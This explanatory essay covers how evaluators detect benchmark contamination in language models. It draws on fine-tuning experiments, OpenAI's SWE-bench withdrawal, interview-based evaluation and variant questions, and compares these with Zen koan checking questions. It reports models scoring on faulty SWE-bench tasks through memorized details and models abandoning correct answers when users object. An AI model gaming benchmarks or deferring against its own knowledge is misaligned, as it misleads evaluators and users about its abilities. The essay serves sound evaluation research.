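| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
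| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

All four gains are clearly distinguishable from zero, but they are surprisingly small given that the training set contained every entry in two formats, 32 times each. Assuming a model either remembered each value or guessed it, it remembered only about 4 to 14 percent of the values. The size of the gains depends partly on settings that Singh fixed in advance, such as how strongly each adapter acted on the model. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half, so the results don't show how much the gains would vary if the training were repeated.

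Gemma gained three times as much as Mistral on database tasks but less on Python, so no standard number of points can be subtracted from a contaminated score. A model can also answer many questions on an ordinary benchmark unaided, and leaked answers to those questions don't raise its score.

The gains were still 3.21 to 10.31 points after rewording, and 2.80 to 5.60 points after Singh renamed the database tables or data fields in the tasks. Rewording wiped out the gains in the MATH experiment, but Schaeffer's models had to recite whole solutions, whereas Singh's needed only a single value. Singh also kept each task's identifying code the same in every version, and that code may have been enough to prompt the answer. The result shows that a memorized association can outlast a change of wording, but it is weaker evidence about reworded questions that have no such code.

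### Answers learned in another language

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, changed the wording more radically. They fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of test questions and then tested them on the English originals. The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The training data always included English practice questions, plus none, 10 percent, 50 percent or all of the translated test.

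English scores rose with every increase in Arabic exposure. Between no exposure and full exposure, Mistral went from 57.7 to 69.0 percent, Llama from 33.2 to 43.1, Gemma from 22.0 to 28.4 and Qwen from 55.3 to 58.1. Two common English-language checks for memorization mostly failed to detect the exposure, so an evaluator who relied on them could have accepted an inflated score.

Extra practice with multiple-choice questions could account for part of the gain, especially for Gemma, which initially scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Models that received more Arabic questions also had larger training sets, and no group received an equal number of Arabic questions from outside the test.

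On a second benchmark, XQuAD, Gemma and Llama improved, but Mistral's score rose at the lowest exposure and then collapsed. XQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer, so a memorized answer is less useful to a model.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had released in August 2024, and advised other developers to stop as well. Its reasons were that models had trained on the solutions and that many of the tests that checked their work were faulty.

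To find evidence of the leak, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem and its official solution, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had retained. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much. All three questioned models reproduced details of some problems. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced the description and exact fix for one problem from its identification number alone.

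This is strong evidence that the models recalled those problems, and therefore had been exposed to them. It doesn't show how many of the 500 problems had leaked, and OpenAI gave no figure for how much the leak had raised any model's score.

The faulty tests offer a clue about score inflation. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it wrote out before answering) mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the problem didn't ask for. It also mentioned roughly when the software had introduced that option.

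Those 31 problems are 6.2 percent of the benchmark. That figure is only a rough guide to how much memory could add to the score in this way, because the model may have guessed some of the missing details, and memory may also have helped it solve sound problems.

The faults also held scores down. About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, had them, so a model that solved only the others would score about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent. Models were close to the point where further progress would depend on the faulty problems, where memory helped more than skill, and OpenAI was right to stop treating small gains as improvements in programming.

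OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder leaks in it. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. This time the reason was faulty tasks, which made up about 30 percent of the benchmark. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Since only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound, models must have been passing some of the faulty ones.

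Memorization is one possible explanation. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit in which 15 to 24 percent of the tasks could not be solved as written, and suggests that a model might need to have memorized the original code to pass them. But OpenAI also found that some tests accepted incomplete repairs, and a model could pass those tests without having seen the answer.

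*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every public ranking include the results of leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. The checks would provide evidence of exposure or recall. The second score would provide some evidence of inflation, but only if the cleaner questions are as difficult as the rest. If they are harder, even a model that has never seen the answers will score lower on them, and the drop will look like the effect of a leak.

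## Follow-up questions

When a monk gives the right response to "Mu", a Rinzai teacher can ask another question about "Mu" and see how he responds, to help judge whether the monk found the first response himself or learned it from someone else. AI evaluators can likewise ask a model about the benchmark answer it has just given. In both cases, the method fails if the monk or model has also memorized answers to the follow-up questions.

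### Checking questions

Rinzai monks call follow-up questions *sassho*, or checking questions. Typical examples are "Divide Mu into two" and "What is the sound of one hand from in front and from behind?" *Capping-Phrase Practice in Japanese Rinzai Zen* explains that the teacher uses them to confirm the monk's first insight and gauge its depth, and that they also push the monk to extend that insight from the undivided reality that Hori calls the Fundamental to particular instances of it. For example, a monk who has grasped the one hand itself still has to find it in front of him, behind him and on top of Mount Fuji.

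Hori writes that a teacher can find out with only a few checking questions whether a monk is repeating something he heard from someone else. His account of meaning suggests why. People who have never tasted what "oaky" refers to can't make sense of the complaint that a wine is too oaky. In the same way, Hori argues, "How old is the sound of one hand?" is senseless to anyone who hasn't had the experience behind it. A monk who knows only the accepted gesture can't work out the next reply from it, though he could memorize that reply as easily as the first.

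The number of questions ranges from about twenty to a hundred or more, depending on the teacher's lineage. A published list from Kazan Genku (1837–1917), a teacher in the Myoshin-ji line, has 22 for "Mu". At Tofuku-ji, a monastery in Kyoto, monks under the teacher Fukushima Keido faced 102 on "Mu" and 96 on the sound of one hand. Monks usually receive these two koans one after the other, and the koans and their checking questions take up the first year or more. Most of the 198 questions must be there to train the monk, since a teacher would hardly need that many just to catch cheats.

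### Eighteen questions on one hand

The 1916 answer book lets readers see how far a borrowed answer would get. Terebess Online's *Gendai sōjizen hyōron* gives an English version of its dialogue on the "one hand" koan, as the Inzan lineage taught it. To answer the koan itself, the student faces the teacher, takes a correct posture and silently thrusts one hand forward. Eighteen follow-up questions come next.

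| No. | What the teacher asks | Accepted reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove that you have heard it. | Thrust out one hand. |
| 2 | They say that hearing it makes you a Buddha. How will you do that? | Thrust out one hand. |
| 3 | How will you hear it once you are ashes? | Thrust out one hand. |
| 4 | What if the sharpest of all swords cuts the hand? | Thrust out one hand, or say that it can't, or hold out the hand and dare the teacher to try. |
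| 5 | Why can't the sword cut it? | Say that the one hand pervades the universe. |
| 6 | Then show me something that contains the universe. | Thrust out one hand. |
| 7 | What is the one hand before birth? | Thrust out one hand. |
| 8 | What is it on the summit of Mount Fuji? | Shade the eyes, admire the view and name some places in sight. |
| 9 | Add a quotation to that. | Recite two lines about clouds, sea and plains. |
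| 10 | Did you hear it from behind or from in front? | Hold out a hand and say that either will do, or caw for behind and chirp for in front. |
| 11 | What will you do now that you have heard it? | Offer to pull weeds, scrub the floor and give the teacher a massage. |
| 12 | If it's so convenient, let me hear it too. | Slap the teacher's face. |
| 13 | How far does it reach? | Put the hand on the floor and say "this far". |
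| 14 | What is it before and after the fifteenth day? | Hold out the right hand for before and the left for after, then join them for the day itself. |
| 15 | What is its sublime sound? | Imitate whatever sound is audible at that moment. |
| 16 | What is its soundless voice? | Stand up abruptly, sit down again and bow. |
| 17 | What is its true sphere? | Compare it to a dream, a phantom or an illusory flower. |
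| 18 | What is its source? | Say that no breeze stirs a grain of sand on the plain, then recite a verse about autumn nights. |

The bare gesture is an accepted reply to six of the eighteen follow-up questions (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7). A student who knows nothing else fails the other twelve. Five of those twelve (8, 10, 12, 13 and 14) also call for a hand, but the student has to add words or do something else with the hand. A student who has learned the whole script passes all eighteen, including the two requests for poetry, because the book supplies the verses. Even number 15, where the right sound changes with the weather, comes with a rule that a student can learn in advance.

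Some of the questions depend on earlier replies. Number 5 makes sense only if the student has just said that the sword can't cut the hand, and number 6 uses the word "universe" from the reply to number 5. A student who memorized isolated replies might get confused here, but one who had read the dialogue in order probably wouldn't.

Suppose that a teacher picks three different questions at random. If the student can answer *k* of the *N* questions in the pool, the chance of passing all three is

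$$P=\binom{k}{3}\bigg/\binom{N}{3}$$

With *N* = 18 there are 816 possible sets of three questions, and in 20 of them the bare gesture answers every question. A student who knows only the gesture therefore has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing. The chance would be one in three with a single question and less than one in a thousand with five. On these assumptions, Hori is right that a few questions are enough.

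A larger pool helps if it reduces the share of questions that the student knows. Someone who has learned the answers to 22 of 100 questions passes three random ones about 1 percent of the time. That student knows more answers than the first but does worse, because they know 22 percent of the pool rather than a third. If the entire pool has leaked, making it larger only gives the student more to memorize.

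In real interviews, teachers choose questions for the particular monk rather than drawing them at random, and they judge his manner as well as his words. If a teacher followed the printed order, the bare gesture would succeed four times in a row, since the easy questions are all among the first seven, but it would fail immediately if the teacher started at number 8. A monk who fails can come back the next day and try something different. Over the whole course of the koan he has to get through far more than three questions, so the gesture alone would not take him far.

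### Verses and essays

Most checking questions call for another gesture or a short reply. Monks also choose lines of verse, called capping phrases, for koans they have passed, which makes them express the same point in a different form. Hori describes the capping phrase as another type of checking question. He once heard a teacher compare the phrase and the koan to wasabi and raw fish, or a bright necktie and a dark suit. The verse has to set off the koan by contrast, so a monk can't find it by looking for lines that mention the koan's subject, such as a hand or a dog.

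Hori struggled with his own first assignment, which was to find a verse for "Mu". He read the phrase book from cover to cover so many times that he lost count, and after some weeks he began to think it contained no suitable verse. His teacher, disgusted, finally gave him a hint. Hori then found suitable verses everywhere, including many he had already read without making the connection. He had passed "Mu" before he started looking, so a monk's failure to find a verse doesn't prove that he borrowed his earlier response. Success after a hint isn't very strong evidence of independent insight either.

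According to Zen tradition, monks once composed these verses themselves. Now they choose from printed collections, which contain several thousand lines from Chinese poetry, histories, Buddhist scriptures and the Confucian and Taoist classics. Choosing is easier, because a monk with no idea what the koan means can keep offering lines until the teacher accepts one, or ask an older monk which line worked. An older monk who passed honestly may well know several, because a teacher who accepts a verse often goes on to discuss the other acceptable verses for the same koan.

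However, the phrase books probably didn't replace a harder test that ordinary monks used to pass. Hori doubts that most monks could ever write Chinese verse, since most had difficulty even reading it. He thinks the books more likely made the exercise possible in monastic training. They weakened the capping phrase compared with the traditional ideal, and perhaps with what a few learned monks could do.

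Senior monks in some monasteries also write about their koans. In the seventh or eighth year, a monk who has passed a koan receives its first few lines as an essay assignment, called *kakiwake*. He identifies the people and places, traces quotations to their sources, explains difficult characters and then sets out the Zen meaning. The teacher returns the essay with comments in red ink and, if satisfied, assigns the next few lines. After weeks or months, the monk has to write a short poem in classical Chinese that looks at the koan in a new way. Hori considers the poem harder than the essay. Monks can get help even with the poem, because a temple priest has put a composition tool online with templates for the complicated rules of tone and rhyme.

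Kazan Genku's curriculum, for example, has 200 koans with 525 assignments. In koan 174, the old master Tokusan comes down to a late meal carrying his bowls, and his disciple Seppo points out that the bell hasn't rung. Tokusan bows and goes back to his room. Another disciple, Ganto, remarks that the master still hasn't understood "the final word". Tokusan sends for Ganto, who whispers something to him. The next day Tokusan's lecture is quite different, and Ganto announces that the master has understood at last but has only three years to live. Tokusan dies three years later.

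The monk must first explain the point of Tokusan's silent bow. He then has to say what the final word is, what Ganto whispered, and what he himself makes of the prediction, adding a capping phrase after each answer. He must also say what would follow if Tokusan had not died in three years. He finishes with an essay on the whole koan. He could find much of the material for the essay in a library, but what Ganto whispered would be harder to look up because the story never reveals it.

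According to Hori, the literary work is pointless without a prior insight, so teachers ask for a demonstration first and an explanation much later. They would be suspicious of a monk who began with a fluent explanation. Language models can explain almost anything fluently, and an evaluator may want to be suspicious for the same reason.

### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, could correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. When researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* to argue that exams designed for people may not work on models.

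Their argument starts from the fact that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs only a question or two to find out. Let an interpretation *f* of a concept label every possible example as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. If 𝓕ₕ is the set of all interpretations that people actually hold, a keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* for which

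$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for every } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A person who gets the keystone questions right must therefore have understood the concept. This inference fails for a model whose interpretation lies outside 𝓕ₕ, because it can answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

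Hori's confidence in a few checking questions depends on a similar assumption about monks, that one who doesn't understand a koan has a mistaken interpretation that a well-chosen question can expose. Leaked answers can make this assumption false for people too, because a monk who has memorized the replies in the 1916 book may have no interpretation for a question from the same list to expose.

To measure the problem, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether something was an example, writing new examples under given constraints, and editing examples so that they would or wouldn't qualify. Some of the poems in the test came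 from competitions held after the models' training data ended, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, so the models were unlikely to have memorized that material.

The models failed 40 percent of the writing tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at writing examples, with 23 percent wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62 percent. When judging examples, the models got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions wrong. The published failure rate for this task is 0.55 because a model that guessed would get half the questions wrong, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would stand for guessing.

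One could object that a single definition is a poor test, since a teacher would want to see a student apply the concept a few times. To check this, the researchers also required several correct judgments for a model to pass. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on ten further questions, which suggests that a handful of follow-ups is not enough to certify a model. Three good replies may be strong evidence of understanding in a monk who has seen no script, but they are much weaker evidence in a model whose mistakes follow no familiar pattern.

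In another experiment, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and the researchers asked it in a separate conversation whether the result qualified. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and o3-mini, a reasoning model from the same company, less than 2 percent. The researchers also had models write and answer new questions related to ones they had answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Claude, for example, correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly called them third cousins. When it graded that answer, it disagreed with it. To catch graders that approve of everything, the researchers had the models write slightly wrong answers as well. Across all the models, about 31 percent of the grades didn't match whether the answer was meant to be right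 or wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat that last result as a minimum for how often models misunderstand, because a grader may also approve a wrong answer. This is too strong, since a badly worded question or a careless slip can cause a disagreement without any confusion about the concept. The claim that no human would show the same pattern also needs more support. They judged from examples of failures that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people. All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

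The experiment doesn't detect leaked answers either, because a model is supposed to learn the definition of slant rhyme from textbooks. The results do suggest asking a model to apply a concept to a specific case rather than explain it. The model has probably read the explanation many times and can repeat it, but recitation helps less with a specific case.

### Interviews with models

Turing suggested questioning machines as an oral examiner would, and by 2024 researchers had begun using another model as the examiner. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, started each interview with an ordinary benchmark question and the tested model's answer to it. GPT-4 then asked up to five rounds of questions about the knowledge behind the answer. In a separate role, GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and ended conversations that had become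 hopeless.

To test the method on models known to have been trained on test answers, Yu and colleagues made three versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. All three had the same chat training. Two were also trained on the answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, either during the chat training or in an earlier stage.

| Version | Benchmark accuracy | Interview score |
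|---|---|---|
| Never saw the test | 52.8% | 66.3 |
| Saw the test during chat training | 69.8% | 56.1 |
| Saw the test in the earlier stage | 76.8% | 51.2 |

The leaked answers raised the second and third models' benchmark scores by 17 and 24 points, while their interview scores fell by 10 and 15. An evaluator comparing the two scores would have good reason to suspect both models. Few experiments more closely resemble a teacher asking a monk with a stolen notebook of answers a question that the notebook doesn't cover.

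The contaminated models did worse in the interview than the uncontaminated one, which is strange because learning some answers by heart shouldn't make a model know less science. According to Yu and colleagues, the contaminated models tended to wander off topic or keep repeating the same mistake. Their ratings fell for relevance and conciseness as well as for accuracy. Training on the test questions may have made them worse at conversation, in which case the interview was partly measuring damage from the way the researchers introduced the leak. A developer who mixed the same questions into a large and varied training set might not cause that damage.

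For the same reason, a low interview score alone doesn't show that a model cheated. Meta's own chat version of the model, which had better chat training, scored 77.9 in the interview, nearly 12 points above the honest version in the table, but was only 5 points better on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues became suspicious of another model, Yi-6B, because it beat GPT-3.5 on average benchmark accuracy (75.4 against 72.1 percent) but did much worse in the interviews (74.3 against 92.1). The mismatch is a reason to investigate, but a model with broad knowledge and poor conversational ability would also produce it.

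The scoring rule also gives more weight to the early rounds. For a conversation of *n* rounds with ratings *s*ᵢ, the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,e^{-i/n}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-i/n}}$$

In a five-round interview, the first reply counts more than twice as much as the fifth. This weighting may be sensible for rating conversations, but it seems backwards for catching borrowed answers, since a reply further from the original question is less likely to be in the training data.

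*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate procedure. The interviewer, GPT-4o, rewrites a benchmark question before asking it, gives feedback if the answer is wrong, and then asks a follow-up question. On mathematics problems, it usually asks the model being tested to explain its reasoning, for example how it worked out how much water a person drinks per mile. On factual questions, it asks for something the first answer left out.

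Follow-up questions separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in mathematics. The six models answered between 82 and 99 percent of follow-ups correctly after solving a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, but between 7 and 56 percent after failing one. The separation was weaker elsewhere. On another set of reasoning problems, DeepSeek-Math answered 42 percent of follow-ups correctly after a success and 41 percent after a failure, so a wrong reply would have been almost no help in judging whether its original answer was sound.

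Kim and colleagues also trained models on the MATH test and found that their interview greatly reduced the resulting advantage. The reduction came entirely from rewriting the opening questions, so it is not evidence about follow-ups. Versions of a small model called OLMoE that had seen the test solved between 56 and 84 percent of the original problems, but only 8 to 15 percent of the rewritten ones. Versions that hadn't seen it solved 5 or 6 percent of the rewritten problems.

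Asking a model trained on MATH for its reasoning may not show whether it has memorized the answer. The benchmark comes with worked solutions, so a model that has memorized an answer has probably memorized an explanation too, like a student who has read Hoffmann's notes on the koans as well as the answers. Asking about a related problem would reveal more than asking for the working.

*JudgeAgent* (2025) describes a more direct test of new follow-ups. The researchers trained models on a benchmark's questions, then compared them with the untrained originals on the benchmark and on new questions that an interviewer model had generated from it. Training raised scores much more on the benchmark questions than on the generated ones. Because the experiment measures each model's gain from its own starting point, the difference can't simply be due to the new questions being harder. The result fits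 the idea that the training supplied answers more than knowledge, and it is better evidence for follow-ups than the fall in interview scores in *KIEval*.

AI evaluators have an advantage over Zen teachers in asking follow-up questions. An interviewer model can write new ones for every conversation, so evaluators don't need a fixed list that someone could publish. But the new questions have no answer key, so the evaluator has to trust a model judge to grade the replies.

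Some procedures called interviews lack this advantage. *Improve MLLM Benchmark Efficiency through Interview* (2025) presents a way to use fewer questions when testing models that handle images. GPT-4o looks at the answers so far and chooses the next question from ten candidates, all from the existing benchmark. This saves time, but a model that has memorized the benchmark can still answer from memory, like the student with all eighteen replies.

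The interviewer in *You're Hired* (2026), which selects models to work together as a team, writes its own questions. It asks each candidate four, each of which must cover a new area, such as programming, factual knowledge or honesty about uncertainty. This is a reasonable way to choose a team, but it can't expose a memorized answer because the interviewer never returns to the subject of an earlier one. Kim and colleagues counted how often a second question depended on the first reply. In MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 two-part conversations, only 27 did. When GPT-4o interviewed a second copy of itself, 54 out of 80 did.

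### Answers that change under challenge

A follow-up can also make a model drop a correct answer. Chatbots often give way when a user objects, so a model that backs down may have recited its answer, or it may have worked the answer out and then deferred to the user. An AI evaluator who wants to know where the answer came from therefore can't treat backing down as evidence of memorization. A Zen teacher has less need to separate recitation from deference. The follow-ups about the sword and the ashes are partly attempts to unsettle the student, and a monk who withdrew his response because the teacher frowned would show little first-hand insight.

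In Kim and colleagues' interviews, the interviewer objects only when it finds an error, so the model should always change its answer unless the interviewer is mistaken. GPT-4o's accuracy on the rewritten MATH problems rose from 44.4 percent at the first attempt to 63.6 percent at the third. Some of that gain is probably real correction, but the procedure wouldn't penalize a model that changed its answer after every objection, because the interviewer doesn't knowingly challenge correct answers. To measure how readily a model changes its answers when challenged, an interviewer would have to question right and wrong ones in the same words.

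Tests of this kind need at least two wordings. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) includes challenges that assert a false answer with varying insistence, from a simple correction to a demand that the model stop repeating itself. It also includes neutral prompts that ask the model to answer from its own knowledge. Some of these continue the same conversation and tell the model to set aside the user's claim, while others start a new conversation or rephrase the original question. If a model gives in to the challenge but answers correctly in a new conversation, it still has the knowledge, and the pressure in the first conversation kept it from using it.

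Repeating the question without challenging the answer gives a baseline, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right, then changes 30 answers when the evaluator calls them wrong and 5 when the evaluator only repeats the question. The challenge accounts for about 25 of the 30 changes, and only the other 5 suggest that the model was unsure to begin with.

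Evaluators can also look at what the model changes its answer to. Some prompts in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) contain a wrong hint, such as a mistaken belief that the user attributes to a professor. The scoring scheme separates wrong answers that match the hint from other wrong answers. A match suggests that the model followed the hint, while a different wrong answer suggests an independent mistake. An evaluator would still want to ask the question without the hint, since the model might have made the same mistake anyway.

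Even a mild follow-up can affect the result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) includes an example in which a model was asked to name a brown, fibrous type of coal. It correctly answered "lignite" when asked directly, but responded that it did not know when the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" before the same question. In another example, a model at first responded that it did not know, then made up a detailed answer when the same words were added. The researchers trained models to respond more consistently to the two forms. That would make follow-ups easier to interpret, though a model can be perfectly consistent about a memorized answer.

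Neutral wording therefore isn't enough to show that an answer came from a leak. The evaluator also needs to know how a model without the leaked answers would respond to the same follow-ups. Yu and colleagues could find out because they had trained both kinds of model, but evaluators of a commercial model usually don't have a version without the leaked answers to compare it with.

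## Altered questions and new questions

Evaluators who have no clean copy of a model for comparison can change the questions instead. If the memorized answer is no longer correct, a model that recites it gets the question wrong. A few of the checking questions in the 1916 answer book work similarly, because the right reply depends on where and when the teacher asks.

### Replies that depend on the moment

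In Terebess Online's version of the dialogue, the answer to the "sublime sound" of the one hand is "pitter-patter" if it is raining and "caw! caw!" if a bird calls. A novice who repeated an older monk's "pitter-patter" on a dry morning would reveal that he had memorized it. When the question is about the summit of Mount Fuji, some students name places they can see from where they are instead of places visible from Fuji.

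But the book also prints the rule behind the examples, so these questions can catch students who have copied a reply but not those who have copied the rule. A benchmark with fresh numbers has the same limitation, since a model that has learned the method for a type of problem will get every version right. An AI evaluator can usually accept this, but a Zen teacher objects to a copied rule as much as to a copied reply.

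*The Gateless Barrier*, a thirteenth-century Chinese koan collection by Wumen Huikai, has a more drastic story about copying. In its third case, the master Gutei answers every question about Zen by raising one finger. A boy who serves him starts doing the same when visitors ask what his master teaches. Gutei hears about this and cuts off the boy's finger. As the boy runs away screaming, Gutei calls to him. The boy turns his head, Gutei raises his own finger, and the boy awakens.

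Gutei keeps the question the same but cuts off the finger that the boy uses to imitate his answer. He already knows that the boy is copying, so he isn't trying to detect anything. Gutei had taken the gesture from his own teacher, Tianlong, so a raised finger couldn't show by itself who understood it. Wumen comments that the awakening had nothing to do with the fingertip. AI evaluators can do something similar with a multiple-choice question by deleting the option that a model would have recited.

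### Hakuin's new koan

A teacher can also ask a question that no notebook covers yet. According to *The Sound of One Hand* (Seo and Addiss, 2010), a study of Hakuin's art, the Japanese monks who brought koans back from China in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries mostly kept the questions and answers of their lineages, and few wrote new ones. Hakuin did write new ones, including "one hand".

He gave his reasons at sixty-nine, in the letter *Yabukoji*. For forty-five years he had urged everyone he met to seek awakening. He had some people doubt their "self" and others work on "Mu", and he estimated that several tens of them had succeeded. Five or six years before the letter, he had started telling everyone to listen to the sound of the single hand. He found that this raised doubt in people much more easily than his earlier methods, and that people's progress under the two approaches was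 as different "as the clouds are from the earth".

He doesn't mention leaked answers. In much of the letter he attacks other Zen teachers, some for sitting in blank silence and others for secretly reciting a Buddha's name in the hope of rebirth in paradise. Since he complains so readily, he would probably have mentioned stolen answers if they had been a main reason for the change.

A notebook of older answers would still have been no help with the new koan, at least for a while. Hakuin also followed it up. Mohr quotes one of his probes for students who had heard the one hand, about Mount Fuji being inside a pocket-sized medicine case, and Seo and Addiss describe a companion koan in which the student had to stop all sounds. But the answers had become fairly standard among the followers of Inzan and Takuju, who came two generations after Hakuin, and in 1916 the answers appeared in print.

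### How evaluators build variants

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one, James writes a three-page letter to two different friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. An evaluator who suspects that models have memorized this problem could change it in several ways.

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
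|---|---|---|
| Rename the people | Priya writes the letters | 624 |
| Use new numbers | Four pages, three friends | 1,248 |
| Alter a premise | James takes every fourth week off | 468 |
| Write a new problem of similar difficulty | Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24; at what price should he sell? | $44 |

Renaming James can show whether a model depends on the original wording, but the model can still answer correctly by reciting 624. The other changes are better at exposing a memorized answer because they make 624 wrong.

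Some evaluators alter premises that a reader would normally take for granted. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stories in GSM8K but redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division for each problem, and states the new definitions in the prompt. For example, if *a* + *b* means 2*a* + *b*, then 3 + 4 is 10. *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), a coding benchmark for medical software, has a probe that keeps the name of a famous clinical instrument but changes its rules, so a programmer who relies on memory will write the wrong program.

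Every variant with a new answer needs a new answer key. Making one is easy for James's letters, and a computer can do it for software. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), a language model alters a program, a computer runs the altered version, and the values it produces become the key. Medicine has no equivalent method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models each tried to make a small, plausible change to each of 150 clinical questions so that a specified different answer became correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts worked. In 57.3 percent of the failures, the change was plausible but not enough to make the specified answer correct. If an evaluator used such a question with the intended new key, a model that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong and seem to be reciting the old answer.

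### Measuring the gap

The basic measure is the gap, the model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the variants. Suppose an evaluator has 200 originals with one variant of each, and a model gives these results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 140 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 12 | 18 |

The model got 170 originals right (85 percent) and 152 variants (76 percent), so the gap is 9 points. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the original was right, *c* the number in which only the variant was right, and *N* the number of pairs, then

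$$G = A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{variant}} = \frac{b-c}{N} = \frac{30-12}{200} = 0.09$$

To check whether chance could explain this, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 158 pairs with the same result on both versions. If the version made no difference, each of the other 42 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 21 would favor the original. The test measures how far the split of 30 to 12 is from that:

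$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{18^2}{42}\approx 7.7$$

If the version didn't matter, an imbalance at least this large would occur with a probability *p* of about 0.006. Comparing 85 with 76 percent as if they came from two separate samples would give a *p* of about 0.02. Pairing the questions makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and hard questions.

A small *p* makes luck an implausible explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show that memory caused it. The variants may be harder because they are longer, have more facts to keep track of or use larger numbers. They may also be ambiguous, as in an example from *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026). In one problem, a shopper has $1,100, spends all but $11, buys four packets of crackers at 25 cents each and spends the rest on pretzels at a dollar each. The answer is 1,088 pretzels. In a harder version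 with baskets of fruit and vegetables, Priya "spent $1100" and ended up with 1 percent of her money as change. The intended answer is presumably still 1,088, but a careful model could read "spent" literally, answer 1,099 and be marked wrong.

The wrong answers can help separate these causes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that after a small edit that changes a question's meaning, a model that relies on memory should keep giving the old answer, while one that reasons should change it. If the model gave the exact original answer in 20 of the 30 losses in the example above, recall would be the likely explanation. Thirty unrelated wrong numbers would look more like ordinary mistakes on harder problems.

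Singh and colleagues found some recall of this kind by accident. Their rewriting had mistakenly changed the numbers in a few problems, making the recorded answers wrong, but models sometimes gave those answers anyway. Those answers would be hard to reach from the problems as written.

The best control is a model that certainly hasn't seen the originals. If it scores 5 points lower on the variants, the variants are probably harder, and only about 4 points of the tested model's 9-point gap still need explaining. Ideally the two models would be about equally capable, because a very weak model fails both versions and shows no gap even if the variants are much harder.

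Senatorov and colleagues used an older model to calibrate a different check, which flags a question as memorized if showing a model other questions from the same benchmark lowers the probability the model assigns to that question. The check flagged 28.2 percent of GSM8K for Qwen3-4B, a small recent model, and 1.3 percent for Pythia-1.4B, whose training text is older than the benchmark. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it flagged 45.9 percent for Qwen and 14.9 percent for Pythia. Pythia can't have memorized MATH, so its 14.9 percent are false alarms, and some of Qwen's probably are too. Without Pythia for comparison, all of Qwen's flagged questions would have looked like contamination.

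### A matched set for school mathematics

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), the data company Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, from scratch and without language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team threw out any problem on which the answers differed. After this check and a final audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. The team removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205.

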